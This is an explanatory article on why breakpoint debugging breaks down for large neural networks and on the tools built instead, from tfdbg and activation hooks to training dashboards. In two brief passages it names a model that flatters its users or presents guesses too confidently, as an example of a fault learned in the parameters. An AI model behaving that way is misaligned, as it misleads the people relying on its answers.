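# Why breakpoint debugging fails for large neural networks, and the tools built instead

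## What breakpoint debugging assumes about a program

Debugging means finding and correcting mistakes in a computer program. A debugger is software that runs another program, halts it at a marked place called a breakpoint, and shows the values its variables hold at that moment. The method depends on a person recognising a wrong value and working back to the line of code that produced it.

Large neural networks, the systems behind modern chatbots and image generators, also run as programs, and a programmer can halt one and read its values much as with an ordinary program. But those values are thousands or millions of unnamed numbers, and nobody specified what any one of them should be. Researchers have built separate tools for this situation.

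### A debugger at work

GDB is a long-established debugger for languages such as C. According to Ubuntu's manual page, its main functions are to start a program, stop it under conditions the programmer sets, let the programmer examine what has happened, and let the programmer change something to see what follows.

Most debuggers have similar commands for this. In *pdb*, the debugger that comes with Python, a programmer can attach a condition to a breakpoint so that the program halts there only when, say, a counter has passed 1,000. The command *step* runs one line and halts again, going inside any function that the line calls. The command *next* runs the called function at nearly full speed and halts on the following line. For a programmer who knows which variable goes wrong but not where, GDB's *Set Watchpoints* documents a command that halts the program whenever the value of a chosen expression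 changes. Developers usually run to a breakpoint and then step through only the part of the program that interests them, as *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) points out.

*Introduction to Debugging*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a running example short enough to follow by hand. The function `remove_html_markup` takes the source text of a web page and returns it without the formatting tags, the instructions in angle brackets such as `<b>` for bold. It reads one character at a time and keeps three variables. `tag` is true while the function is inside a pair of angle brackets. `quote` is true while it is inside a quotation within a tag, where an angle bracket counts as plain text. `out` collects the characters to keep.

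Given the input `"<b>foo</b>"`, quotation marks included, the function should return `"foo"`. Instead, it removes the quotation marks, keeps the tags, and returns `<b>foo</b>`.

A programmer might set a breakpoint on the line that tests for a quotation mark, run the function on that input, then step twice.

| Stop | Next line to run | `tag` | `quote` | `out` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the test for a quotation mark | false | false | empty |
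| 2 | the line that flips `quote` | false | false | empty |
| 3 | the start of the next pass | false | true | empty |

At the first stop, the function has read only the opening quotation mark, and all the values are correct. After one step the values are unchanged, but the function has reached a line it should have skipped, because this quotation mark is outside any tag. After the second step, `quote` is true while `tag` is false, which should never happen because `quote` is meant to track only quotations inside tags.

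So the programmer looks at the condition that let the function enter this branch: `c == '"' or c == "'" and tag`. Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition accepts a double quotation mark anywhere but a single quotation mark only inside a tag. Putting parentheses around the first two comparisons fixes the bug.

The programmer can check this diagnosis before editing the code. Python's debugger can change a variable while the program is paused, and setting `quote` back to false at the third stop makes the function return `foo`. This removes the tags, so the wrong value of `quote` had let them through. The quotation marks are still missing because the function had already taken the branch that drops them, but adding the brackets fixes both problems.

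### From defect to failure

*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) describes the chain of events that makes such a search possible. A programmer leaves a defect in the code. When the defective line runs under the right conditions, a variable takes a wrong value, which Zeller calls an infection. Later lines use that value to compute more wrong values, until one reaches the output and somebody sees a failure. In the example, the missing brackets were the defect and `quote` held the first wrong value, which made the program mishandle every angle bracket that followed.

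A defect does not always cause a failure. The same faulty function handles `<b>foo</b>` correctly because that text has no quotation marks, and in other programs a later line may overwrite a wrong value before anyone notices. But Zeller holds that every failure can be traced back to a wrong value, and every wrong value to a defect. A programmer can therefore work backwards from the failure, looking for the step that takes in correct values and produces a wrong one.

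In this search, a programmer can read the variables to see what happened in one run, but proving that a suspected value caused the failure requires changing it and seeing the failure disappear. That experiment works only if the program behaves the same way each time it runs. Zeller adds that a cause need not be a mistake. For example, a virus that arrives by e-mail causes damage, even though an e-mail may legitimately contain anything. Zeller writes that without a formal specification "there are no errors, only surprises", because calling something an error requires a specification of what is correct.

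Even ordinary programs are difficult in all these respects. Zeller drew a single state of the GNU C compiler, which translates C code into machine code, and it contained 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them. One bad reference was enough to crash the compiler, and a full run passes through millions to billions of such states. Specifications, where they exist, often cover only a program's inputs and outputs. Even for a function as small as `remove_html_markup`, a check that the final text is correct would be as complicated as the function itself, according to *Introduction to Debugging*.

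Partial knowledge of the program makes the work manageable. The bad reference in the compiler broke a rule that its data must always obey. In `remove_html_markup`, one added line can check on every pass that either `tag` is true or `quote` is false, which would have halted the faulty version at the second character. Someone who understood the program could write this check because the variables already had known meanings.

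### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of many small computing units. Each one, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and gives out a single number:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1, the unit outputs 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7.

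The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The 0.7 is an activation, a number the network computes anew for each input. The units, or neurons, form layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Arrays called tensors hold the parameters and activations. A forward pass is one run from the input through every layer to the output.

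A language model is a network that reads and predicts text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model that has received "So long and thanks for" gives a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", and less to every other token. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 forward passes.

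Most large language models share one design, the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the name residual stream for this running sum. A layer makes two additions to it:

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention moves information from one token's stream into another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately, and in a language model "neuron" usually means one unit of an MLP block. *Talking Heads* showed, in experiments on two language models, that layers write information into small parts of the stream and later layers read it from there. A programmer might compare the stream to one global variable that every function reads and adds to, with no named part reserved for any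 function.

Nobody writes the parameters by hand. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training code computes a loss, which measures how far off the prediction was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if that token was "all", and about 1.11 if it was "the".

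A procedure named backpropagation then works out how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Gradient descent uses the answer to move every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The fraction is the rate at which the loss L changes with the weight w, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that developers choose. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further to follow instructions, match people's preferences and reason through problems with checkable answers. All of this training is based on the network's output. The data contain no right answer for a neuron in the tenth layer, so that neuron can produce whatever helps lower the loss.

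### Mistakes in the code and faults in what the network learned

Some neural networks go wrong because of a mistake in the code that trains the network or the code that serves it, meaning the code that runs the finished network for users. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) discusses a developer who asked on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, why a network would not learn. The developer had picked a loss unsuited to sorting inputs into classes and had left out the function f in the first two layers. These are defects in Zeller's sense, because they are on particular lines that somebody can edit.

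They were still hard to spot, because the program ran to the end and only its score was bad. Wardat and colleagues built a tool that monitors the numbers during training for problems such as infinite values or weights whose average has stopped changing. On 40 faulty networks taken from real programming questions and projects, it detected a fault in 34 and located it in 21. The best of the checks built into Keras, the library used to write the networks, detected 32, and none of those checks located any faults. The result is encouraging for this kind of fault, though locating it about half the time is less certain than the brackets in `remove_html_markup`. The same researchers note that a wrong answer does not prove that a bug exists, since no network classifies everything correctly.

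Other faults can arise without a defective line of code. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model may learn to associate professors only with men if its training text often continues "The professor said that" with "he". The training code has done what it was meant to do, which is lower the loss on that text. A programmer who steps through the trained model will see correct multiplications and additions all the way to the word "he". The unwanted behaviour is in the parameters, possibly spread over a great many of them, and no programmer wrote it. The same is true of a model that flatters its users or presents guesses too confidently.

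A bug in the code can also cause faults in a model's learned parameters. For example, the code that prepares the training text might cut every document short, and the model would learn from the damaged text. An engineer with an ordinary debugger could find and fix that bug within the hour, but the parameters would stay the same until someone retrained the model.

### The five assumptions

Debugging `remove_html_markup` went quickly because five things were true of the function. Some of them also hold for neural networks, the first almost completely.

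1. The programmer can halt the run at a meaningful step. In the function, every stop fell between two lines that a person had written for a purpose. A forward pass has natural halting places as well, at the least between one layer and the next, and engineers can read and overwrite the activations there. Google even built a debugger, tfdbg, for networks written with its TensorFlow library.

2. There are few enough values to read. Three variables fit into one glance. The compiler's 42,991 do not, though its authors can narrow them down by name and by what each is for. Language models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions, by Jurafsky and Martin's count, and the activations come on top of that.

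3. Somebody knows the correct value. Testers use the term test oracle for whatever supplies it, and in the example the oracle was the programmer's own rule about `quote`. For the output of a network there is often an oracle of some kind, since a sum has a right answer and a bilingual reader can judge a translation. For an activation halfway through there is usually none.

4. Each value has a known meaning. The variable `quote` meant something because a person chose the name and then wrote code that was supposed to respect it. Training gives no names to neurons. Whether some of them nevertheless have a meaning that a person can discover is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about the answer.

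5. A wrong value leads back to a local cause that somebody can repair. This often holds for mistakes in training or serving code. It is much more doubtful for learned behaviour, where, as Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), in *iNNspector*, remark, an error often has no definite link to a source. The source of a habit may be thousands of documents, and an engineer who edits a parameter to remove the habit also changes what the network does with every other input that depends on that parameter.

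## Pausing a neural network in mid-computation

A debugger can pause a neural network in mid-computation only if the software running the network provides a point where it can stop. Early versions of Google's TensorFlow library did not. A programmer wrote Python code that described the network as a graph, in which each node was an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and tensors passed along the connections between nodes. This code did none of the arithmetic itself. It gave the graph to the function `Session.run`, which carried out the whole computation and returned only the final result.

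A Python debugger treated TensorFlow's `Session.run()` call as a single statement, as Cai (2017) points out in *Debug TensorFlow Models with tfdbg*. A programmer could halt before or after it, but the *step* command could not go inside, because the work happened in C++ code beneath Python. GDB can halt C++ code, but it would show TensorFlow's own internal variables without connecting them to a particular node or tensor. Cai, Breck and colleagues explain in *TensorFlow Debugger* (2016) that TensorFlow also rewrote the graph to make it faster before running it, and then worked on several nodes at once, so there was no single current line to stop at.

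An early remedy, Eric Jang's *TensorDebugger* (TDB), let a programmer set a breakpoint on a node, evaluate one node at a time and read each result. The project is no longer maintained, and its page directs users to Google's debugger, tfdbg.

### The TensorFlow Debugger

tfdbg has three parts. The Analyzer records tensors while the graph runs. For every node that the programmer wants to watch, it inserts two extra nodes into the graph. The first copies the node's output, because another thread might overwrite the original before anyone reads it. The second writes the copy to a file or, when training runs on several machines, sends it to a central server. Files are necessary because the tensors from a single run can exceed the computer's memory. The Analyzer also displays the graph that TensorFlow actually ran, which after the rewriting usually differs from the one the programmer described.

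The NodeStepper is the closest of the three to GDB. It halts at a chosen node, where the programmer can read or overwrite any tensor and then continue. To reach that node, it runs only the operations the node depends on, and it stores their results so the next command can reuse them. If a command changes one of the network's parameters, the NodeStepper discards every stored result that depended on the old value. Because it can supply any node with any input, the programmer can also return to an earlier node or jump ahead to one whose inputs have not been computed yet. In the 2016 version, the NodeStepper worked only on a single machine.

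The RunStepper halts between calls to `Session.run`, which in training usually means between parameter updates.

Both steppers can halt on a condition, as *pdb* can, but in tfdbg the condition can depend on the contents of a tensor or on earlier runs. Cai and colleagues give the example of halting when the loss starts to rise. Such conditions work very well for one kind of fault.

### Finding the first bad number

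Computers use special values for the results of some impossible calculations. The logarithm of zero gives minus infinity, and zero times infinity gives NaN, short for "not a number". Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad operation can fill a network with NaNs within a single training step. The programmer then has to find where they began in a graph with thousands of nodes.

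TensorFlow's tutorial for Debugger V2, the successor to tfdbg, works through such a case. A small network is learning to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy starts at 21.6%, drops to 9.8% after one training step and stays there, about what random guessing among ten digits would give. The program does not crash or print an error.

The debugger lists 499 alerts for NaNs and infinities. The earliest is in the 88th of 600 recorded tensors, the output of a logarithm, where one of 1,000 elements is minus infinity. The logarithm's input, a tensor named `probs`, holds the probabilities that the network gave to each digit, and one of them is exactly zero. The debugger links the logarithm to line 216 of the source code, inside the loss function.

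That line multiplies each logarithm by a label, which is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. If the zero probability belongs to a wrong digit, the product is 0 × −∞, which is NaN. The loss and the gradients then become NaN too, and gradient descent writes NaN into the parameters. The network can no longer predict anything, so its accuracy never recovers. Replacing any probability below one millionth with one millionth before taking the logarithm fixes the problem.

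This is the same search that found the missing brackets in `remove_html_markup`. The programmer did not need to know what most of the 600 tensors were for, or what they should have contained, because a NaN is wrong almost anywhere it appears. Few other faults are this easy to recognize from the values alone, since a model's tensors contain ordinary numbers even when it flatters its users.

Debugger V2 no longer halts the program. It records the run so that the programmer can move back and forth through it afterwards. In the mode used for this search, it records only how many elements of each tensor are negative, zero, positive, infinite or NaN. According to TensorFlow, the debugger made training a transformer on a GPU take about 15% longer in the mode that records no tensor data and about 50% longer in the others.

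### Line-by-line execution, and compiled code

PyTorch, a rival library from Facebook, avoided the problem by running each operation as soon as Python reached the line. Print statements and standard debuggers therefore "all work as expected", as Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) write in *PyTorch*. A programmer can put a breakpoint between two layers and read the tensor passed between them. On a GPU, Python queues each operation and moves on before the chip has finished, but PyTorch handles the waiting itself, so users hardly notice.

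Paszke and colleagues were willing to give up 10% of speed for convenience, but not 100%. As networks grew, speed mattered more. PyTorch 2 introduced `torch.compile`, which turns a programmer's Python code into a faster graph before running it, and some of the old debugging problems came back.

In an example from PyTorch's documentation, a function computes y = x², then returns (n + 1) × y if n is zero or more, and y / n otherwise. When a programmer calls the compiled function with n = 2, the resulting graph only squares x and multiplies the result by 3. The graph contains neither the `if` nor n, so a breakpoint on the line with the `if` would not pause it.

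Adding a print statement does not help much either, because it makes the compiler split the graph in two, which loses some of the speed gained by compiling. PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* (2026) presents commands that print tensors without splitting the graph. PyTorch's *Introducing depyf* (2024) describes an older tool that translates the compiler's output back into Python files. The programmer runs the program once to produce the files, sets breakpoints in them, and runs it again to step through the generated code as usual.

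Sometimes the compiler causes the error. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) documents cases in which `torch.compile` left out operations it did not support and returned wrong results without a warning. Stepping through the original source would not reveal the error, because the machine ran the compiled code instead.

PyTorch has a tool that finds compiler errors by comparing two runs. *DebugMode*, by Pawakapan and Yu, gives an example in which a compiler with a deliberate bug replaces a cosine with a sine. The tool runs the function with and without compilation and logs the sum of the absolute values of each operation's output. Both logs show 4.57 after the first operation, but after the second, one shows 6.22 and the other 5.76, so the fault is in the second operation. The uncompiled run supplies the correct values that a programmer would otherwise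 have to know. This method finds only compiler mistakes, because both runs use the same parameters and would reproduce any faulty behavior the network had learned.

### Hooks

Researchers who study trained networks seldom want to pause the computation to inspect it. Instead, they use hooks, which are functions that run whenever the forward pass reaches a certain point and can read or change the activations there. A hook is like a breakpoint with code attached, and a programmer who does want to pause the computation can start *pdb* from inside one.

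Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) show in *NNsight and NDIF* how little code this takes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the prompt "The truth is the". A hook in layer 16 set three neurons, numbers 394, 5490 and 8929, to 10. The model then continued with a word such as "lie" where it would have written "truth". The edit takes six lines with PyTorch's own hooks and three with NNsight, their library. It is the same kind of experiment as setting `quote` back to false mid-run, but there the programmer could tell from the variable's name that it was the one to try. A neuron's number, such as 5490, gives no clue that the neuron is related to truth or lies.

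Several libraries make hooks easier to use, and they differ mainly in how a researcher describes an experiment. TransformerLens gives every point in the network a fixed name. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* lists, for example, `blocks.5.attn.hook_q`, which identifies one set of activations in the attention part of layer 5. A single command runs the model and stores the activations at all these points, and the library now covers more than 9,000 models, according to TransformerLens. Researchers still have to work out what the activations represent, because the names only identify their location in the network.

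In pyvene, the researcher lists the changes as settings, which others can download and repeat. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as it processes "The capital of Spain is". They set three activations to zero, or replace them with the values from "The capital of Italy is", which is called activation patching. A hook fires every time its component runs, and some networks reuse the same component for each item in a sequence. pyvene therefore counts the calls and acts only on the one the researcher chose, much as a conditional breakpoint can pause a loop at a chosen iteration.

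NNsight is meant for models too large for most laboratories to run. A model with 530 billion parameters, for example, takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. With NNsight, researchers write the experiment on their own computer and send it to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded. To make this possible, NNsight first turns the experiment into a graph and runs it later, together with the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that the rest of the program cannot directly access the tensors in the meantime, and the researcher has to mark in advance which ones to bring back. The old `Session.run` worked in a similar way, although NNsight at least lets the researcher place code anywhere inside the call.

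### Models in use

Pausing is hardest in a model that is answering real users, because the methods that make serving fast interfere with it. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, had no built-in way to read or change activations as of March 2026. The paper offers a plug-in that does both.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that reads activations during live use and describes the difficulties of doing so. To save time, vLLM combines many users' requests in one forward pass. A hook therefore receives a single large tensor whose rows belong to different people. The arrangement changes as requests arrive and finish, so Undercurrent has to work out at every step which rows belong to whom. If a hook makes the computation wait, every user in the batch waits too.

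vLLM also normally records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it without going back to Python, so hooks written in Python never fire. An operator has to switch this feature off and accept slower serving. And in Llama models, vLLM delays one addition until the start of the next layer. A hook that takes the obvious output of a layer gets the MLP block's contribution alone, when the researcher wanted the whole residual stream. No error appears, and the tensor has the expected shape. Undercurrent does the missing addition itself, and Khatri checked the results against a second system that runs the same model more simply.

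Undercurrent passes the activations to probes, small classifiers that check for a property such as toxicity. The model can wait for a probe to finish, which lets the probe end the reply early, or keep running while the probe only observes. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took a tenth of a second per activation. When GPT-2 waited for it, output fell from 21.3 tokens per second to 9.9. When the library instead discarded activations that the probe was too slow to process, the speed stayed near 20, but the probe missed about half of all activations. These figures come from a small model on a laptop without a GPU. On a GPU each token takes far less time, so the same probe would slow the model proportionally more, though Khatri has not yet measured by how much.

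### The size of a step

With the right software, a programmer can halt a network almost anywhere, but it is less obvious where halting is useful. A step can be defined in several ways. The table gives rough counts of each kind of step for a 500-token reply from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and uses nearly all of its parameters once per token. The counts exclude the extra work of reading the prompt.

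| Step | Stops in the reply | What the programmer reads at each stop |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication | about 4 trillion | two numbers and their product |
| One layer | 16,000 | a list of unnamed numbers for each token |
| One token | 500 | a word or piece of a word |

A debugger could pause a neural network after a multiplication, a layer or a token. Every multiplication will be correct, whatever the model outputs, so checking them won't reveal a mistake in the text. Layers are more promising because engineers chose those boundaries, but no engineer decided what the model should have computed by layer 16. Tokens are readable, and a person can often point to the word where a calculation went wrong, but that word is already in the output, so a debugger adds little.

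When the model is part of an agent, a debugger can pause between larger steps. An agent is a program that prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out with tools such as a file editor, returns the result to the model and repeats. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for agents that write software. It pauses the agent before and after each request to the model and each use of a tool. At each pause, the developer can edit the prompt, the model's reply, the instruction to the tool or the tool's result, then let the agent continue. Connecting the debugger to three existing agents required changing only 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

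Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper with twelve students and doctoral researchers. Half used AgentStepper and half read the agents' log files in an ordinary editor. Each person looked for two bugs that had made agents fail, with 12 minutes for each bug. The log readers succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts. The AgentStepper users succeeded in 6 of 10, after the researchers excluded one participant who already knew the agents. In one case, a tool reported that it had changed a file when it had not. AgentStepper displays file changes after every action, so a developer could compare the report with the file and see that the file had not changed, but the output of layer 16 can't be checked by a comparison like this.

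The study is small. Because participants worked with recordings of finished runs, it is better evidence for dividing a run into meaningful steps than for halting it live. The two groups scored almost the same on a separate test of how well they understood what an agent had done, 67% with AgentStepper and 64% without. Both bugs were mistakes in the agent's ordinary code, where one would expect a debugger to help.

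AgentStepper treats the model's work between prompt and reply as one step, just as *pdb* treated `Session.run`. To find out why the model chose a bad action, a developer has to look inside that step. Hooks make it easy to read the residual stream after any of the 12 layers in the smallest version of GPT-2. The result is hard to interpret because it consists of 768 numbers per token, none of which has a name or a known correct value.

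## How many numbers there are to inspect

768 numbers per token is very few by current standards. A person reading one number a second without stopping would need about 222 years to read all the parameters of a model with 7 billion, and about 31,700 years for a model with a trillion.

The model also computes new activations for every token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each. That makes 458,752 neuron activations per token, or about 459 million for a 1,000-token prompt. Someone reading one activation per second would need about five days for a single token and more than fourteen years for the prompt. These counts exclude attention and the residual stream, which adds 4,096 numbers per token after every layer. The model does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for nearly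 every parameter.

The larger models in the same family have more layers, and more neurons in each layer.

| Llama 3 model | Layers | MLP neurons per layer | Neuron activations per token | Years to read the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 250 |
| 70B | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 | 2,200 |
| 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 | 12,800 |

Someone debugging the training of such a model has even more numbers to inspect. Meta trained the 405B model on about 16 million tokens per step, so each step produced more than 100 trillion neuron activations across thousands of GPUs, and the parameters changed after every step.

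### Names and structure

People debug large conventional programs even though these hold billions of values too. A photo editor with a 24-megapixel picture open holds 72 million colour values. If its brush paints too wide a line, the programmer can ignore all of them and look at a variable with a name like `brush_width`. Types narrow the search further, since a month must be between 1 and 12 and a reference must point to something that exists.

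A neural network has names as well, but only for whole tensors. One weight matrix in an MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, so a single name covers about 59 million numbers. They all have the same type, and each can take almost any value. Only some of the neurons matter for any one token, but a programmer can't tell from the names which ones to skip.

Names do help with a network's overall structure. TensorFlow's graphs had so many nodes that standard drawing software produced a tangle even for the library's introductory example. *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes the Graph Visualizer, which Google built to draw them legibly. The tool moves minor nodes, such as constants and logging operations, to one side. It groups the others by the names programmers gave them in the code, so a whole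 layer becomes one box the user can open. It also merges lines between the same two boxes into one and highlights repeated structures.

Google's developers used the diagrams to check that their code had built the network they intended, or to find the name of a tensor they wanted to examine elsewhere. Wongsuphasawat and colleagues report that many renamed their nodes until the diagram matched their own idea of the model. The tool could reveal a missing or misplaced layer. But in one of their examples, a single node named `weights` stands for 7,840 numbers, and the diagram doesn't help developers inspect them.

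### What a summary leaves out

Developers usually summarize each tensor's values with a few statistics, such as the mean, minimum and maximum, or with a histogram, a bar chart of how many values fall in each range. Another common summary is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. For example, the norm of 3 and 4 is 5. During training, developers often plot the norm of the gradient, the list of slopes ∂L/∂w for all the parameters. This reduces billions of numbers to one line, which rises when the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in the parameters.

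*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes how such a line helped engineers who were training a language model for finance. After about 12,000 steps, or four and a half days, the gradient norm began to climb, and the loss on text held back from training made sudden jumps. The engineers then plotted the norm of each component's weights separately. All followed a similar, harmless trend except those of a component in layer 1 that rescales the numbers for each token to a standard size. Its weights had begun to behave oddly at about the time the gradient norm started to climb. This narrowed the search to one component, but the engineers still had to work out why it was different.

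A summary can also hide the value that matters. Suppose a layer produces 1,000 activations, of which 999 are 0.1 and one is 50. Their mean is about 0.15, the same as if every activation were 0.15. A histogram with ten equal bins from 0 to 50 puts 999 values in the first bin and one in the last. If the first bar is 300 pixels tall, the last is less than a third of a pixel, too small to see. The maximum shows the 50, but it would be the same if the other 999 values were all zero or all 49.

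Real language models contain values this extreme. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a very few activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, an older model from Meta, they occur at two fixed positions, 1415 and 2533, in a token's list of numbers. The tokens affected are the first one in the text and the first full stop or line break.

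The model depends on these activations, and they stay nearly the same whatever the input. An alarm that went off at extreme values would therefore go off on every prompt, even when the model was working normally. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, have since traced their appearance to a single number among the inputs to one MLP block. A developer would need to know all this about a model before deciding whether its maximum was suspicious.

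### Instruments for a training run

The most familiar summary is the loss curve, but two very different training runs can produce the same one. If the loss is pictured as height in a valley, one run may descend slowly because its steps are too small, while another descends just as slowly because its steps are so large that it jumps from one wall to the other. The first run needs a higher learning rate and the second a lower one, but a developer can't tell which is which from the loss curves alone.

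Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021) note in *COCKPIT* that an ordinary debugger gives access to every weight in a network, but that this "rarely yields insights". Their debugger, a library for PyTorch, computes a set of statistics during training and displays them as "instruments".

One instrument, α, distinguishes the two runs. At each step, Cockpit fits a parabola to the loss along the direction in which the parameters moved. It then rescales positions along that direction so that the starting point is −1, the parabola's minimum is 0, and the point at the starting height on the other side is 1. α is where the step ends on this scale. If the loss is x² and the step starts at x = −2, a move to −1 gives α = −0.5, a move to 0 gives α = 0, and a move to 2 gives α = 1. An α near −1 therefore means the step covered little of the distance to the minimum, while an α near 1 means it overshot to about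 the same height on the other side.

| Instrument | What it measures | What a developer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and update size | how far the parameters are from their starting values, and how far the last step moved them | whether training is still making progress |
| Gradient norm | how steep the loss is | whether small steps come from flat ground or a low learning rate |
| Gradient tests | how much the gradients from individual examples disagree | whether each step uses enough examples |
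| Curvature | how sharply the loss bends, on average and in its sharpest direction | whether training may become unstable |
| Histograms | how the gradient values are distributed, in the whole network or one layer | whether part of the network has stopped learning |

One experiment used a network trained on images whose colour values ran from 0 to 255, when the usual settings expect 0 to 1. A developer who looked at the images would not notice the error, because display software adjusts the scale automatically. Training produces poor results but no NaNs. Cockpit's gradient histogram covers a fixed range of about −1 to 1, so the wrongly scaled data stood out immediately.

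Another experiment compared two networks that differed only in the function f that each neuron applies. One learned much better than the other, yet histograms of all their gradients looked alike. Separate histograms for each layer showed that several layers of the worse network had gradients of almost zero, so those layers could hardly learn. The combined histogram had hidden this because the layers near the output had far more parameters, and so contributed most of the gradients.

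Schneider and colleagues also tested α on four small image tasks. In all the good runs, the typical step went past the valley floor, although classical theory recommends stopping there. The best α varied by task, so a developer could not simply set the learning rate to reach a fixed value.

Cockpit slows training less when it takes measurements less often. On a small image classifier, training took 1.5 times as long when the least demanding set of instruments ran at every step. With the full set, training took 21 times as long when the instruments ran at every step, but only 1.3 times as long when they ran at every 64th step.

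These experiments show that the instruments can reveal faults that are not visible in the loss curve. They are weaker evidence that developers using them would find those faults on their own, because the researchers chose the examples and did not run a user study. Schneider and colleagues designed Cockpit for diagnosing training that goes badly. They leave ordinary coding errors to ordinary debuggers, and they treat a finished model's wrong answer to a particular input as a separate problem that Cockpit does not address.

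### Choosing where to look

Separate charts for every layer give the developer many more charts to read. Spinner and colleagues designed iNNspector to guide developers to the right one. They first interviewed three developers, who wanted to compare versions of a model, inspect activations more than weights, and get automatic warnings about careless mistakes.

The resulting tool, iNNspector, has three levels. The top level shows all the versions of a model as a family tree. Opening a version shows its layers, and opening a layer shows a selection of its neurons and the largest weights connecting them. At each level the user can attach charts, such as a histogram of a layer's activations. To help the user choose where to start, iNNspector scores each tensor for "interestingness", using statistics such as its variance, its extremes and how lopsided its values are. It then colours the layers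 and models from blue for low scores to red for high ones.

The researchers demonstrate this on a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The compressed values should include negative numbers. The scores highlighted two layers with lopsided activations, and a histogram of one contained only positive values. The diagram of that layer showed that the developer had accidentally added a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As with `quote`, someone had decided in advance what the values should look like.

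Four people tried the tool in sessions of about two hours. All of them completed the first two tasks in 22 to 40 minutes. An optional third task contained the stray function, along with a corrected version of the model. The participants found the difference by comparing the two diagrams but noticed little improvement in the corrected model, perhaps because both versions produced blurry images. So in this task they relied more on the network's structure than on its values.

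All four participants said that iNNspector made the data easier to access. One worried about having too much on screen at once, and another doubted that it took less effort than ordinary statistics. The study had no comparison group, and two of the four had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the tool. The study is some evidence that developers can use iNNspector, but it doesn't establish that the tool helps them find more faults.

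Storage is another difficulty. The researchers saved 18 small models for handwritten digits, each at eleven points in training, along with sample activations. The files took up about 70 gigabytes, or some 350 megabytes per saved copy. The researchers suggest storing summaries instead when the data grow too large, but this requires deciding in advance what a future developer will want to know.

### What developers use

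Many developers work with simpler tools. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked researchers how they deal with faults. Some relied mainly on print statements, data logs and small test runs. One had written scripts that record the details of every failure in a table. Another asked ChatGPT to write debugging code and refined it with further prompts. The researchers also used Weights & Biases and Comet, two commercial dashboards that chart training progress. A respondent to the screening survey had found a fault by checking the minimum and maximum of each layer, much as iNNspector does automatically.

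Participants complained that existing tools rarely suggested a cause or a remedy. One wanted a tool that would respond to a rising test loss with advice such as lowering the learning rate. But participants doubted that full automation would work, because a tool that automates everything has to rely on more assumptions about the model.

Zohra and Johnson started with 228 survey responses but had interviewed only four people, all academic researchers, so we can't tell from their study how common these habits are. Programmers also use print statements to debug other software. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) cites earlier research in which programmers did not use their code editor's debugger in 91% of sessions.

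The largest laboratories now use dashboards. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose software lets researchers compare thousands of training runs and analyse measurements across layers (OpenAI, 2025). Neptune records thousands of these measurements per run, according to TechInformed. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has seven large weight matrices in each of its 32 layers, so plotting five statistics for the weights and five for the gradients of every matrix would produce 2,240 charts.

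A fault may not show in the charts that developers watch most closely. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared a correct training program with one that fetched the wrong starting numbers for some tokens when several GPUs shared the work. The two loss curves took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3%. Stepping through the code was also difficult, because PyTorch runs backpropagation automatically and leaves few places to set a breakpoint.

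Recent tools therefore check parts of a training run directly instead of waiting for a summary to look odd. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses on newly released language models. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across five models and three training libraries. In 32 of them, training continued without an error message while the loss kept falling.

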